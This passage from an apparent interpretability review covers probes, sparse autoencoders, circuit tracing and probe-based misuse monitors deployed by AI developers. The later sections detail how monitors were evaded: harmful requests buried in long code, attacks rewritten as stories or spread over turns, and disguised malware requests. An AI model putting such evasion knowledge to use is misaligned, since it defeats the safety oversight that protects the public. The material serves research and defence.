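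The typical error is to choose a threshold on data with equal numbers of positives and negatives and then use it where positives are rare. If one prompt in 10,000 is harmful, a probe that catches every harmful prompt but also flags 1% of harmless ones will raise about 100 false alarms for each real case. Tyagi and Heimersheim therefore report, alongside the AUC, the share of positives that a probe catches when it may flag only 1% of negatives. When they tested email-spam probes on text messages, adding negatives to a few positives in the training data raised the AUC by 0.012 but lowered the share caught by three percentage points.

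### Testing on shifted data

A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a tool was built on and those it receives in use, such as the one caused by the software update that pads warehouse quantities to two digits. Smith and colleagues explain that a shift can reveal when a probe has learned a correlate of the concept rather than the concept itself. If a probe has learned noise, meaning accidents of its particular training examples, its score will drop on new examples from the same source. A probe that has learned a correlate will still score well on those examples, and its score will drop only when the source changes and the correlate no longer goes with the concept.

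They built their shifted test set from different collections of prompts. They also trained the probe on harmful prompts with four kinds of jailbreak and tested it on two others. To make the task harder, they wrapped harmful-looking text in innocent requests. A training prompt might ask how many words the text contained, for example, while a shifted test prompt might ask for the text in capital letters or for synonyms of its key words.

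A linear probe got an AUC of 0.999 on the 3,850 shifted examples. The team was surprised by this and expected that such probes could already monitor frontier models with little compute. The result depends on the team having first removed question marks and other formatting differences. It also covers only two new jailbreaks, both of a familiar kind, so it doesn't show how the probe would respond to an attack nobody had thought of.

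### Whether the model uses what the probe reads

A probe can pass all these tests even when the model doesn't use the information. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) created such a case in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* by training networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs of past-tense sentences. Tense never varied, so it was useless for the task. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of network on an equal amount of ordinary data.

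A probe for tense did equally well on networks that needed tense for their task and networks that didn't. In one typical design, it scored 82.9% on those that needed it and 82.8% on those that didn't, compared with 50% for guessing. Much of the information came from the ready-made word representations the networks started with. When the networks started with random representations instead, the scores fell to about 63%, still above chance and nearly the same for both groups.

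Ravichander and colleagues then built an artificial task of deciding whether two strings begin with the same letter. They inserted the letter *c* at random into half the strings, which did not affect the correct answer. A probe could still detect the *c* well above chance, though less accurately in smaller networks.

One can test whether a model uses a property by removing that property from the model's activations and seeing whether its behavior changes. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this with BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. They trained a linear classifier to read a property from the final activations, deleted the directions it relied on, and trained another on what was left. They repeated this until the classifier did no better than always guessing the most common label, and then measured how well BERT still predicted words.

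Deleting anything may do damage, so they also deleted an equal number of random directions. Before any deletion, BERT's accuracy was 94%.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Guessing the most common label | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
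| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Elazar and colleagues found that probes could identify phrase boundaries well from BERT's representations, yet removing that information did not make BERT worse at predicting words. Across the six properties they tested, they found no correlation between a probe's accuracy and how much removing the property hurt BERT's predictions, though six is a small sample.

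The random deletions also lowered accuracy a lot in some rows, which suggests that the method removed too much. For grammatical relations, it deleted 738 directions from activations 768 numbers long. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for the first three properties. With the original method, random deletion now lowered accuracy more than targeted deletion for two of them, so the drop from targeted deletion could no longer count as evidence that BERT used those properties.

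They then tried a gentler method, which deletes one direction per label, based on the difference between average activations. For fine-grained part-of-speech labels, this meant deleting 45 directions instead of 765. Word-prediction accuracy fell from 94% to 65%, while deleting 45 random directions left it at 94%. BERT does seem to use parts of speech, but it loses far less accuracy without them than the original experiment suggested.

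Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not have the data to retest phrase boundaries. The original finding is less vulnerable to the same problem, because a method that removes too much should produce false signs of use, and the original test found no sign of use. But that test covered only one point in the network, and Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries earlier. When they hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, removing phrase-boundary information did lower prediction accuracy by about one percentage point.

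The best layer for reading a property may also differ from the layer where removing it has the most effect. *LEACE* (2023), which introduced another precise method of deletion, removed part-of-speech information from BERT one layer at a time and found an effect mainly at layer 11, although probes read that information best from earlier layers. If an intervention at the layer with the highest probe score does nothing, a practitioner should therefore try other layers before concluding that the model doesn't use the concept.

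### Searching without labels

A probe can find only a concept that someone has thought of and labelled. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no labels. They rest on the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has numbers per activation, by giving each concept its own direction and having only a few active at once. An SAE turns an activation *h* into a list of feature strengths *z*, and then uses *z* to rebuild the activation:

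*z* = *f*(*W*ₑ*h* + *b*ₑ)

*ĥ* = *W*ₔ*z* + *b*ₔ

The function *f* sets most of the strengths to zero, for instance by replacing every negative value with zero. Each column of *W*ₔ is the direction of one feature. In the standard version, training minimises the average of

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

The first term is the error in rebuilding the activation, and the second adds up the feature strengths, which pushes the SAE to use few features at a time. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a less accurate copy. An SAE for Llama-3-8B in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) had 131,072 features, of which 80 to 320 were typically active.

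The features come without names, so a person or a language model reads the texts on which a feature is most active and writes a description, which may be wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that picked out Italian subjects with an AUC of 0.989, although its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

If SAE features match the concepts a model works with, a probe that uses only a few of them should be less likely to pick up correlates and should hold up better when the data shift. Smith and colleagues tested this on harmful intent. No single feature could separate even the training examples. About 20 features together could, and they also did well on new examples from the same source, but they did distinctly worse than a plain linear probe on the shifted set. Training the SAE further on chat data closed about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAE's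 reconstruction of the activation also did worse under the shift, so part of the problem was that the reconstruction had lost relevant information.

Kantamneni and colleagues ran a much broader comparison, with 113 datasets. They tested conditions that might favour SAEs, such as few examples, few positives, wrong labels and shifted data. Where they could, they imitated a practitioner who tries several methods and keeps whichever does best on validation data. Adding SAE probes to the methods tried did not improve the final result on average.

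A feature that responded to mentions of living rooms had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on their French translations, because it was not active on the French phrase for "living room" at all.

The same paper shows how a weak baseline can make a new method look better than it is. SAE probes that read only the last token beat the alternatives on 2.2% of datasets. When the SAE probes could use every token, they won on 19.6%, but the ordinary probes were still reading only the last token. Once the ordinary probes could use every token too, the SAE probes won on only 8.7%.

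Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that such experiments do not test the main claims for SAEs. Marks argued that even a perfect dictionary of a model's concepts might not yield probes that generalise better, because a classifier built from a few concepts is not guaranteed to do so. Marks thought a fairer test would have people use their understanding of the features, for example by discarding those irrelevant to the task. Marks had helped to remove a gender cue from a classifier this way without labelled examples of gender, though deleting gendered words from the text was later found to work well too. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that detecting harmful intent matters in practice, so a large gap there counts against SAEs whatever its cause.

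In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) argued that SAEs are good at suggesting explanations researchers had not expected, but do worse than linear probes and steering when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change. Most of this evidence fits that distinction. An SAE feature alerted the DeepMind team to the question marks, and the team doubted that they would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone. SAEs may only make such discoveries more convenient, though, since Kantamneni and colleagues also found their stray full stops with a plain probe.

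Several results from 2026 support the unfavourable half of Nanda's verdict. In *SynthSAEBench*, where the right answers are known, the best SAE had an F1 score of about 0.88, while linear probes scored 0.974. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports a probe that predicted errors in a particle's estimated direction with an AUC of 0.925, while no single SAE feature passed the tests for that concept. But the SAE separated two kinds of detector activity that a standard statistical method had merged.

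Studies in which SAEs perform better on classification do not necessarily contradict this. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that these studies differ from the negative ones in their features, baselines and way of combining tokens.

Korznikov and colleagues raise a problem for the favourable half too. They trained SAEs while keeping either the feature directions or the patterns that activate the features at or near their random starting values. These SAEs did almost as well as fully trained ones on the usual measures. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 on an automated test of how well a language model's descriptions fit the features, and 0.69 against 0.72 on probing with a few features. On artificial data with 3,200 known features of varying frequency, three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%.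 The recovered features were almost all among the most common.

A feature that responds to question marks can still expose a faulty dataset, even if its direction started out random. But the fact that a feature is easy to describe is not good evidence that the model itself uses the concept described. Someone looking for a rare fault also cannot assume that the dictionary contains a feature for it. Once a feature has led to a hypothesis, the sensible next step is to collect labelled examples and test the feature like any other signal.

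### What a checked signal supports

Suppose a team has taken a harmful-intent probe through every step. From the held-out results, the team can claim that the probe separates harmful from harmless prompts of the kinds collected, with a stated rate of misses and false alarms. If the probe also beat a suitable control, the team can rule out the shortcut that control targeted. If the probe did well on shifted data, the team can extend the claim to the jailbreaks and sources in that test.

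That is enough for sorting prompts, because the result doesn't depend on whether the model uses the same information as the probe.

To support a claim about the model's own behaviour, researchers need to intervene on the direction. But even if deleting it changes how often the model refuses, and deleting random directions does not, the direction could track threatening vocabulary that usually accompanies harmful requests rather than the harm itself. To check this, researchers can write harmful requests in polite language and run the tests again.

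A low score is much weaker evidence than a high one, because a new kind of harmful prompt may not produce the pattern the probe learned.

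## Tracing how a model computes a result

A team that has thoroughly checked its harmful-intent probe still doesn't know which parts of the model produce the signal it detects, or what later layers do with that signal. To find out, researchers have to trace the computation, starting from one narrow behaviour because the parts of a network that matter for one task may do nothing for another.

### From a behaviour to a circuit

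A narrow behaviour in a language model can be as small as predicting the next token of one prompt. For example, a model continues "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Researchers then write a second prompt that differs only in the detail they want to study. If they replace Dallas with Oakland, the right answer becomes Sacramento.

For activation patching, they run the model on both prompts and save the activations. They then run the Dallas prompt again, but at one layer and one token they overwrite the activation with the one from the Oakland run. If the answer moves towards Sacramento, that spot carries information about the city or its state. To measure the movement, let *m* be the model's score for "Sacramento" minus its score for "Austin":

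effect of the patch = (*m* after patching − *m* on Dallas) / (*m* on Oakland − *m* on Dallas)

If *m* is −6 on the Dallas prompt and +6 on the Oakland prompt, a patch that raises it from −6 to −3 has an effect of 0.25. An effect of 1 means the patch changes *m* as much as changing the city in the prompt does.

Repeating this for every layer and token shows where the information is as it moves through the network. Covering a 12-token prompt in a 32-layer model takes 384 runs, and testing single neurons takes far more. A shortcut called attribution patching estimates all the effects together. For each location, it multiplies the difference between the two saved activations by the sensitivity of *m* to a small change there. The estimate is poor where the effect is not proportional to the size of the change.

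After locating the important parts of a model, researchers still need to explain how those parts produce the result. They patch only what one part passes to another, keep the connections that matter, and work out what each part contributes. This gives them a proposed circuit, which they test by predicting what the model will output after a change they have not yet tried, then making that change.

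*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to draw an attribution graph for a single prompt. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes the information at each token with thousands of neurons. Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the Anthropic team trained a substitute for the MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder. It resembles an SAE, but it reproduces what the MLPs add to an activation rather than the activation itself. Its features therefore stand in for steps of the computation, and researchers can trace how one feature influences another.

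The substitute makes errors, so for each prompt the team adds a correction that makes its results match the original model's exactly. They also hold attention fixed at the pattern the original model used. The influence of an earlier feature *s* on a later feature *t* is then a simple product:

influence of *s* on *t* = *a*ₛ × *w*ₛₜ

Here *a*ₛ is how active the earlier feature is, and *w*ₛₜ is the strength of the connection on that prompt. The influences arriving at a feature add up to its total input. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so an algorithm removes the least important ones. This typically cuts the number of features and other nodes tenfold while reducing the behaviour explained by about 20%. Researchers then label the remaining features and manually group those that play the same role.

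### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) presents such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The model might have memorised that sentences like the Dallas one end in "Austin", or it might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas. The answer is the same either way, so nobody could tell from it which the model had done.

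In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activated others that favour naming a capital city. Both routes led to features that favour the word "Austin".

That graph described the substitute model, so the team tested it on the original. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas and Austin features weakened, the features for naming a capital barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave answers that were not capitals.

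They then ran the Oakland prompt and noted which features represented California. In the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. Similar swaps worked with places that are not US states, though some required a stronger intervention.

If the model had only memorised the sentence, changing its internal representation of the state should not have produced the new state's capital. This is also stronger evidence than most steering experiments provide, because the two-step account predicted which answer would appear, not just that the answer would change.

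The graph also contained direct connections from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas, so the model was using a shortcut alongside the two-step route. One prompt cannot show how much each route contributes for other cities, and a model could plausibly rely more on the shortcut for pairs of cities that often appear together in its training text.

### Adding 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers 95 when asked for 36 + 59. When Lindsey and colleagues asked how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

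The attribution graph showed a different method. One route estimated the total as "near 92". Another used only the last digits and something like a memorised table, in which numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together these give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The team's graph for the longer conversation, which included the request for an explanation, showed the same features behind the answer.

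Lindsey and colleagues say training caused the mismatch between the model's explanation of its arithmetic and the method it uses. The model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in text, and it learned to do arithmetic through a separate process that gave it no access to its own method.

Someone who believed the model's explanation would expect the wrong kinds of mistake. Forgetting to carry gives 85 instead of 95, and this mistake always makes a total too low. The traced method doesn't carry, and a bad estimate of the sum's size could make its answer ten too high as easily as ten too low.

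The trace also revealed a connection that researchers were unlikely to have thought of testing. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was active in astronomical tables, where the model had to predict the minute at which an observation ended, and in citations of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 36 of *Polymer* came out in 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the team replaced the feature with the one for adding a 9 and a 9, the model changed its predicted year from 1995 to 1998.

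How a model computes a sum matters to anyone who treats the model's description of its method as evidence of what it did. A user who only wants the sum doesn't need to know, since checking the answer is quicker than tracing the computation.

### What a mechanism costs and how much it covers

Lindsey and colleagues chose the Dallas and addition cases from among their successes. They estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say that even in these cases the graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

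In March 2025, understanding the circuit for a prompt of a few dozen words took a person a few hours. At three hours each, a thousand prompts would take one person about a year and a half. If the success rate of about a quarter held, that work would produce about 250 satisfying accounts. Training the transcoder is a large extra expense, although researchers can spread it over many prompts.

The accounts also leave much unexplained. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a reconstruction error of about 22%. In the graphs, this error appears as nodes that influence other nodes but that nobody can interpret. Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs in an 18-layer research model with a transcoder and did not correct for its errors. The modified model and the original agreed on the most likely next token half the time, on prompts chosen to exclude the easiest predictions.

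Cutting a graph down to a readable size reduces how much it explains. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph of 236 nodes scored 0.87 for completeness, which measures how much of the input to important nodes comes from features rather than errors. The default setting produced a graph of 55 nodes, which scored 0.70, and a graph of 27 nodes scored 0.58.

The method can fail completely on unusual inputs. When someone disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, the model refused, but nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were errors, so the team could not trace what had triggered the refusal. Disguised requests are among the inputs that safety researchers most want to understand, so an average over ordinary prompts probably overstates how useful the method is to them.

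Until 2025 researchers had no common test for comparing ways of finding circuits, the parts and connections a model needs for a task. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) introduced a benchmark with four tasks and five models, half of which scores circuit-finding methods. On that half, the best methods were those based on attribution and those that learn by optimisation which parts to keep.

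The other half scores methods that look for a particular variable, such as the state in the Dallas example. Researchers change the variable inside the model and check whether the output changes as it should. The best method was distributed alignment search, which learns from labelled examples which directions to swap. SAE features did no better than the model's raw neurons, which is one reason to question whether an SAE is worth training.

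Later that year, teams competed on the benchmark in a shared task. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods improved the search for circuits, as did discarding parts whose contribution was unstable. Non-linear methods improved the search for variables, but this gain calls for some caution because a flexible method may itself compute part of what it appears to find in the model, like the larger probe that memorised random tags in Hewitt and Liang's experiment.

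MIB measures whether a method finds the right parts of a model. A circuit can score well even if nobody can say what any of its parts does, so progress on the benchmark makes the parts easier to find, but researchers still have to interpret them.

### What changed after March 2025

The first attribution graphs held attention fixed, so they could show that information had moved from one word to another but not why. In one test, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to choose which of three options was the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced its answer, "B", to a feature active on the correct option, but did not show how the model had identified that option as correct.

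In May, Anthropic (2025) released tools that let anyone draw attribution graphs for popular open models. In July, it extended the graphs to attention by identifying which pairs of features make a model attend to one word rather than another.

That November, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave 129 two-option questions to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which answered all of them correctly. When they added a statement that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. By tracing attention, they linked the drop to an interaction between features that detect harm and a feature linked to refusal, which together turned attention away from the correct option. Suppressing the refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%.

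The team presents this work as preliminary. The repair needed only a signal, and someone who simply tried out refusal directions might also have found it. But the trace also showed why the model gave wrong answers, which a successful repair alone would not have done.

In November 2025, researchers at OpenAI published the work behind Gao's easier-to-interpret models. They forced most of the weights in small language models to be zero, so that each neuron connected to only a few others. One of these models had to close a quoted string in a Python program with the matching quotation mark. In its circuit, one neuron detected the opening mark, another recorded whether it was single or double, and attention copied that record to the end of the string.

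The zero weights made the models less capable for their size. Using larger models reduced the trade-off between capability and interpretability, but the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Commercial models have many thousands of times more. The work shows that a network can learn a task in a form people can follow, though existing models may not have done so.

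Other work has returned to individual neurons instead of using trained dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons clearly worse than transcoder features on all their measures. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, got better results for neurons using a different measure of each neuron's influence. Circuits made of neurons needed no more parts than circuits made of SAE features, and about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model matched a verb to its subject. They also repeated the task of naming a state's capital from one of its cities. Small groups of neurons handled steps such as identifying the state from the city, and steering those neurons changed the answer.

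*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that researchers gave up on neurons too early. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves. In preliminary audits of one open language model, about 90% of these halves had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata warns that the new figure depends on how many weak activations one includes and what one considers a single job.

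A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives firmer numbers for another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token to a few of its many blocks of neurons. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in those blocks raised the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by only 2.9%. The researchers also had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions of them. Given a description, a second model could tell a passage that activated the neuron from random text 95% of the time. This approach could greatly reduce the time people spend labelling neurons.

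Anthropic published its own case for neurons on 23 November. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B was active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Those inputs have little in common, but the neuron contributed the name "John" in both cases. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

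Shone and Dunlap read those contributions with a tool called the J-lens, so their estimate depends on how accurate its readings are. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) reported in *Circuits Updates* that noise from some positions in the text corrupts the J-lens, and offered an improved version.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons chosen without any training usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, though better than a keyword search. Steering models with these neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods.

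Even when neurons are easy to describe, there may be too many to follow. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep on every token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The paper, a reply to Tigges and colleagues, also points out that their count left out one block of neurons that is active on every token. With that block included, their model keeps about 18% of its active neurons rather than 7.8%.

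These findings are compatible, because keeping 286,000 neurons preserves everything the model does with a token, while about 100 are enough to match a verb to its subject. Using neurons may well have reduced the work needed to trace a narrow behaviour, since there is no dictionary to train. Researchers are still far from explaining everything a large model does on even one token.

### Why a circuit can look right and be incomplete

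If the Anthropic team had found only the route from Dallas through Texas to Austin, replacing the Texas features with California ones would still have produced Sacramento, and the circuit would have looked complete. Researchers can look for a second route by suppressing the Texas features without replacing them. If Austin is still the model's top answer, something other than those features is producing it.

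Researchers can disable everything outside a circuit to see whether the circuit alone produces the behaviour. They can also disable only the circuit to see whether the behaviour disappears. If the model has another route to the same behaviour, the circuit passes the first test but fails the second.

An attribution graph shows only active features, so it misses causes that consist of a feature being switched off. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for being unable to answer are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. Researchers found this mechanism by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin. If the model makes up an answer about a half-familiar name, part of the explanation is that the "can't answer" features were inactive, and the graph doesn't show them.

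Researchers can also mislabel features, even in arithmetic. Ameisen and colleagues at first thought the feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was a feature for totals that end in 5, because the texts that activated it often continued with a 5. They noticed the mistake when they plotted its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Nobody can list every request a model might refuse, so similar mistakes about refusal features would be much harder to catch.

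A circuit may also apply only to the wording that researchers studied. GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma 2 each use different mechanisms for different phrasings of a well-known task in which the model must work out which of two people received an object. A circuit found on one phrasing therefore needs testing on others before researchers describe it as how the model does the task.

A successful intervention can be weaker evidence than it appears. When Ameisen and colleagues altered a feature, they held the MLPs' contributions fixed across a range of layers, so agreement with the graph inside that range was partly guaranteed. They also usually picked the range that produced the largest effect, changed several features at once, and checked the direction of the result but not its exact size. They regard changes in the model's output as the best evidence, because agreement there is not guaranteed in this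 way.

The researchers compared the influence the graphs assigned to one feature over another with the effect of removing the first feature. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They also made the same changes in the substitute model and the original. The effects were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew with each further layer. Claims about two neighbouring steps are therefore safer than claims about a long chain of steps.

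In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) compare the state of the field to a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found activity in the fish that appeared to track human emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. Méloux and colleagues point out that interpretability methods, including some that use interventions, can give plausible explanations of networks whose weights are random. A team can check for this by running its whole procedure on a copy of the model with randomised weights. If that produces an equally convincing circuit, the original circuit is weak evidence of how the trained model computes its result.

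They also recommend testing an explanation against specific alternatives. For 36 + 59, the obvious alternative is the carrying method that the model described. When the team suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. That result fits both the traced method and carrying, because 9 plus 9 also carries a 1. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, the model answered 91, although adding 6 to 6 should have given 92. Better evidence against carrying is that the route inside the model that estimated the size of the total stayed mostly intact when the last-digit route was damaged. If the model were carrying, its work on the larger digits would depend on the last digits, so the damage should have spread.

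## Monitoring deployed models with internal signals

A company that runs a model for the public has to decide, often while the model is still answering, whether a user wants help with a weapon or a break-in. It cannot trace a circuit for every conversation, so several leading developers have started using probes instead. This is the clearest example of interpretability being used outside research.

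The main alternative is a text monitor, a second language model that reads the conversation and judges it. If the second model is about as capable as the first, monitoring can double the cost of the service, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). A probe needs far less computation because it uses activations the monitored model has already computed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes work at Anthropic, estimates that a linear probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small separate model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

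### Labels and probe design

Anyone building a monitor must decide how much text each label covers. The DeepMind team gave each prompt a single label. Cybersecurity experts collected short attack prompts and harmless requests that resemble them, such as a question about how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. Anthropic's team gave one label to each exchange (a user's request and the model's reply), using a classifier built on Claude Sonnet 4.

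Reflection AI, which makes the large language model Beam, labels much smaller units. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes how a language model split recorded sessions into passages, each containing one request, action or explanation, and then worked through a fixed set of policy questions about each passage. If the possible answers led to different verdicts, the passage stayed unlabelled. This gave the team more than a million labelled passages for training.

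To compare passage labels with whole-session labels, they trained matched probes on each and scored both by AUC restricted to false-alarm rates up to 10%. The passage-label probe scored 0.900 at picking out harmful requests within a session, while the session-label probe scored 0.641. The session-label probe was slightly better at deciding whether a session contained any harm, at 0.958 against 0.947. A developer who wants to stop a single harmful step therefore needs finer labels than one who wants to select sessions for review.

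Labels for whole exchanges create a difficulty during training. A harmful exchange may begin with a harmless paragraph, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for scoring that paragraph as harmless. Cunningham and colleagues get round this by giving each token's error its own weight:

*w*ₜ = exp(*z*ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(*z*ₛ/τ)

Here *z*ₜ is the probe's current score at token *t*, averaged over the last 16 tokens, and τ controls how sharply the weight favours high scores. Tokens the probe scores as harmless get little weight, so it can score the opening paragraph correctly with almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, any token it scores as harmful gets a large weight, so false alarms incur a large penalty.

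The probes differ in size. Anthropic's is linear and uses all layers at once. It missed about 1.4% of recorded jailbreaks, and versions that used fewer layers did worse. DeepMind's passes each activation through a small neural network before scoring it. Reflection AI's uses a single layer and a network of about 350,000 parameters that keeps a running memory, so each score also reflects earlier messages.

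### Why the Gemini probes failed on long inputs

Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens. A probe gives every token a score, so its builders need a rule for combining the scores, which is called pooling. The simplest rule is to average them:

score = (1/*n*) Σⱼ *w* · *h*ⱼ

Suppose a harmful request has 50 tokens that score +10 each, and every other token in the prompt scores −1. If 50 harmless tokens surround the request, the average is 4.5 and the probe flags the prompt. With 9,950 harmless tokens, the average falls to about −0.9 and the probe doesn't flag it.

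Kramár and colleagues placed harmful requests among large amounts of computer code. A linear probe that averaged its scores across tokens missed 99.13% of the requests. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, missed 87.88%.

Taking the highest score anywhere solves that problem but creates another, because a long harmless prompt offers hundreds of thousands of chances for a stray high score. The team settled on a compromise that averages within a sliding window of ten tokens and then takes the highest average:

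score = maxₜ (Σⱼ αⱼ*v*ⱼ / Σⱼ αⱼ), with *j* running over the ten tokens that end at *t*

Here *v*ⱼ is the score of token *j* and αⱼ is its learned weight. A harmful request now only has to stand out within its own ten tokens, and a single stray token is less likely to trigger an alarm.

| Method | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.13% | 0.5% |
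| Attention probe over all tokens | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| One version of the highest-score probe | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Ten-token windows (the selected probe) | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 6.06% | 0.7% |

Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The other probes in the table were trained only on short prompts.

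A monitor that scores text during generation can use a running average instead, as Cunningham, Peng and colleagues proposed in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. Each new average mixes the latest token's score with the previous average, so the system needs to store only one number. When Kramár and colleagues tried a linear probe with a running average, it missed 1.73% of the long attacks but flagged 13.55% of the long harmless prompts and three-quarters of a set of harmless conversations about security. Anthropic's later probe also uses a running average but is trained differently, so these figures may not apply to it.

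The selected probe also missed 26% of attacks that unfolded over several turns and 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text, missed 14% and 21% respectively.

### Thresholds and second opinions

DeepMind chose its threshold by minimising a weighted error on validation data:

weighted error = Σ *w*ᵢ*e*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ

Each *e*ᵢ is the error rate on one dataset. The weight is 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. The team chose these weights because real attacks are very rare, and because an occasional false alarm is much more tolerable on a security question than in everyday use.

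With a single threshold, the probe has to classify every case, including the doubtful ones. A cascade uses two thresholds. The system passes prompts that score below the lower one, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to a larger model that reads the text. When Kramár and colleagues sent 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weighted error was lower than with either the probe or Flash alone. They also report a cascade that beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. The uncertainty in these comparisons is large, and many error bars overlap.

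Anthropic's cascade has one threshold. If the probe's score exceeds it, the exchange goes to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the final score combines the two:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Keeping the probe's score in the sum helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's and the classifier's scores on jailbreak attempts agreed less than those of two text classifiers.

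In December 2025, Anthropic ran this system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a shadow deployment, meaning it scored live conversations without acting on them. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. The system used about a fortieth of the compute of an earlier design that ran one classifier on every exchange. An intermediate design used a cascade of two models, and replacing the first with a probe cut compute about eightfold. The rest of the reduction came from using a cascade and from more efficient classifiers.

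The probe mainly saved money. The intermediate cascade had flagged 0.036% of traffic, slightly less than the new system. Testers found one serious weakness in the new system after about 1,700 hours of attacks. They had found five in the intermediate cascade, but had made nearly three times as many attempts. The difference is too small to show that the probe made the system safer.

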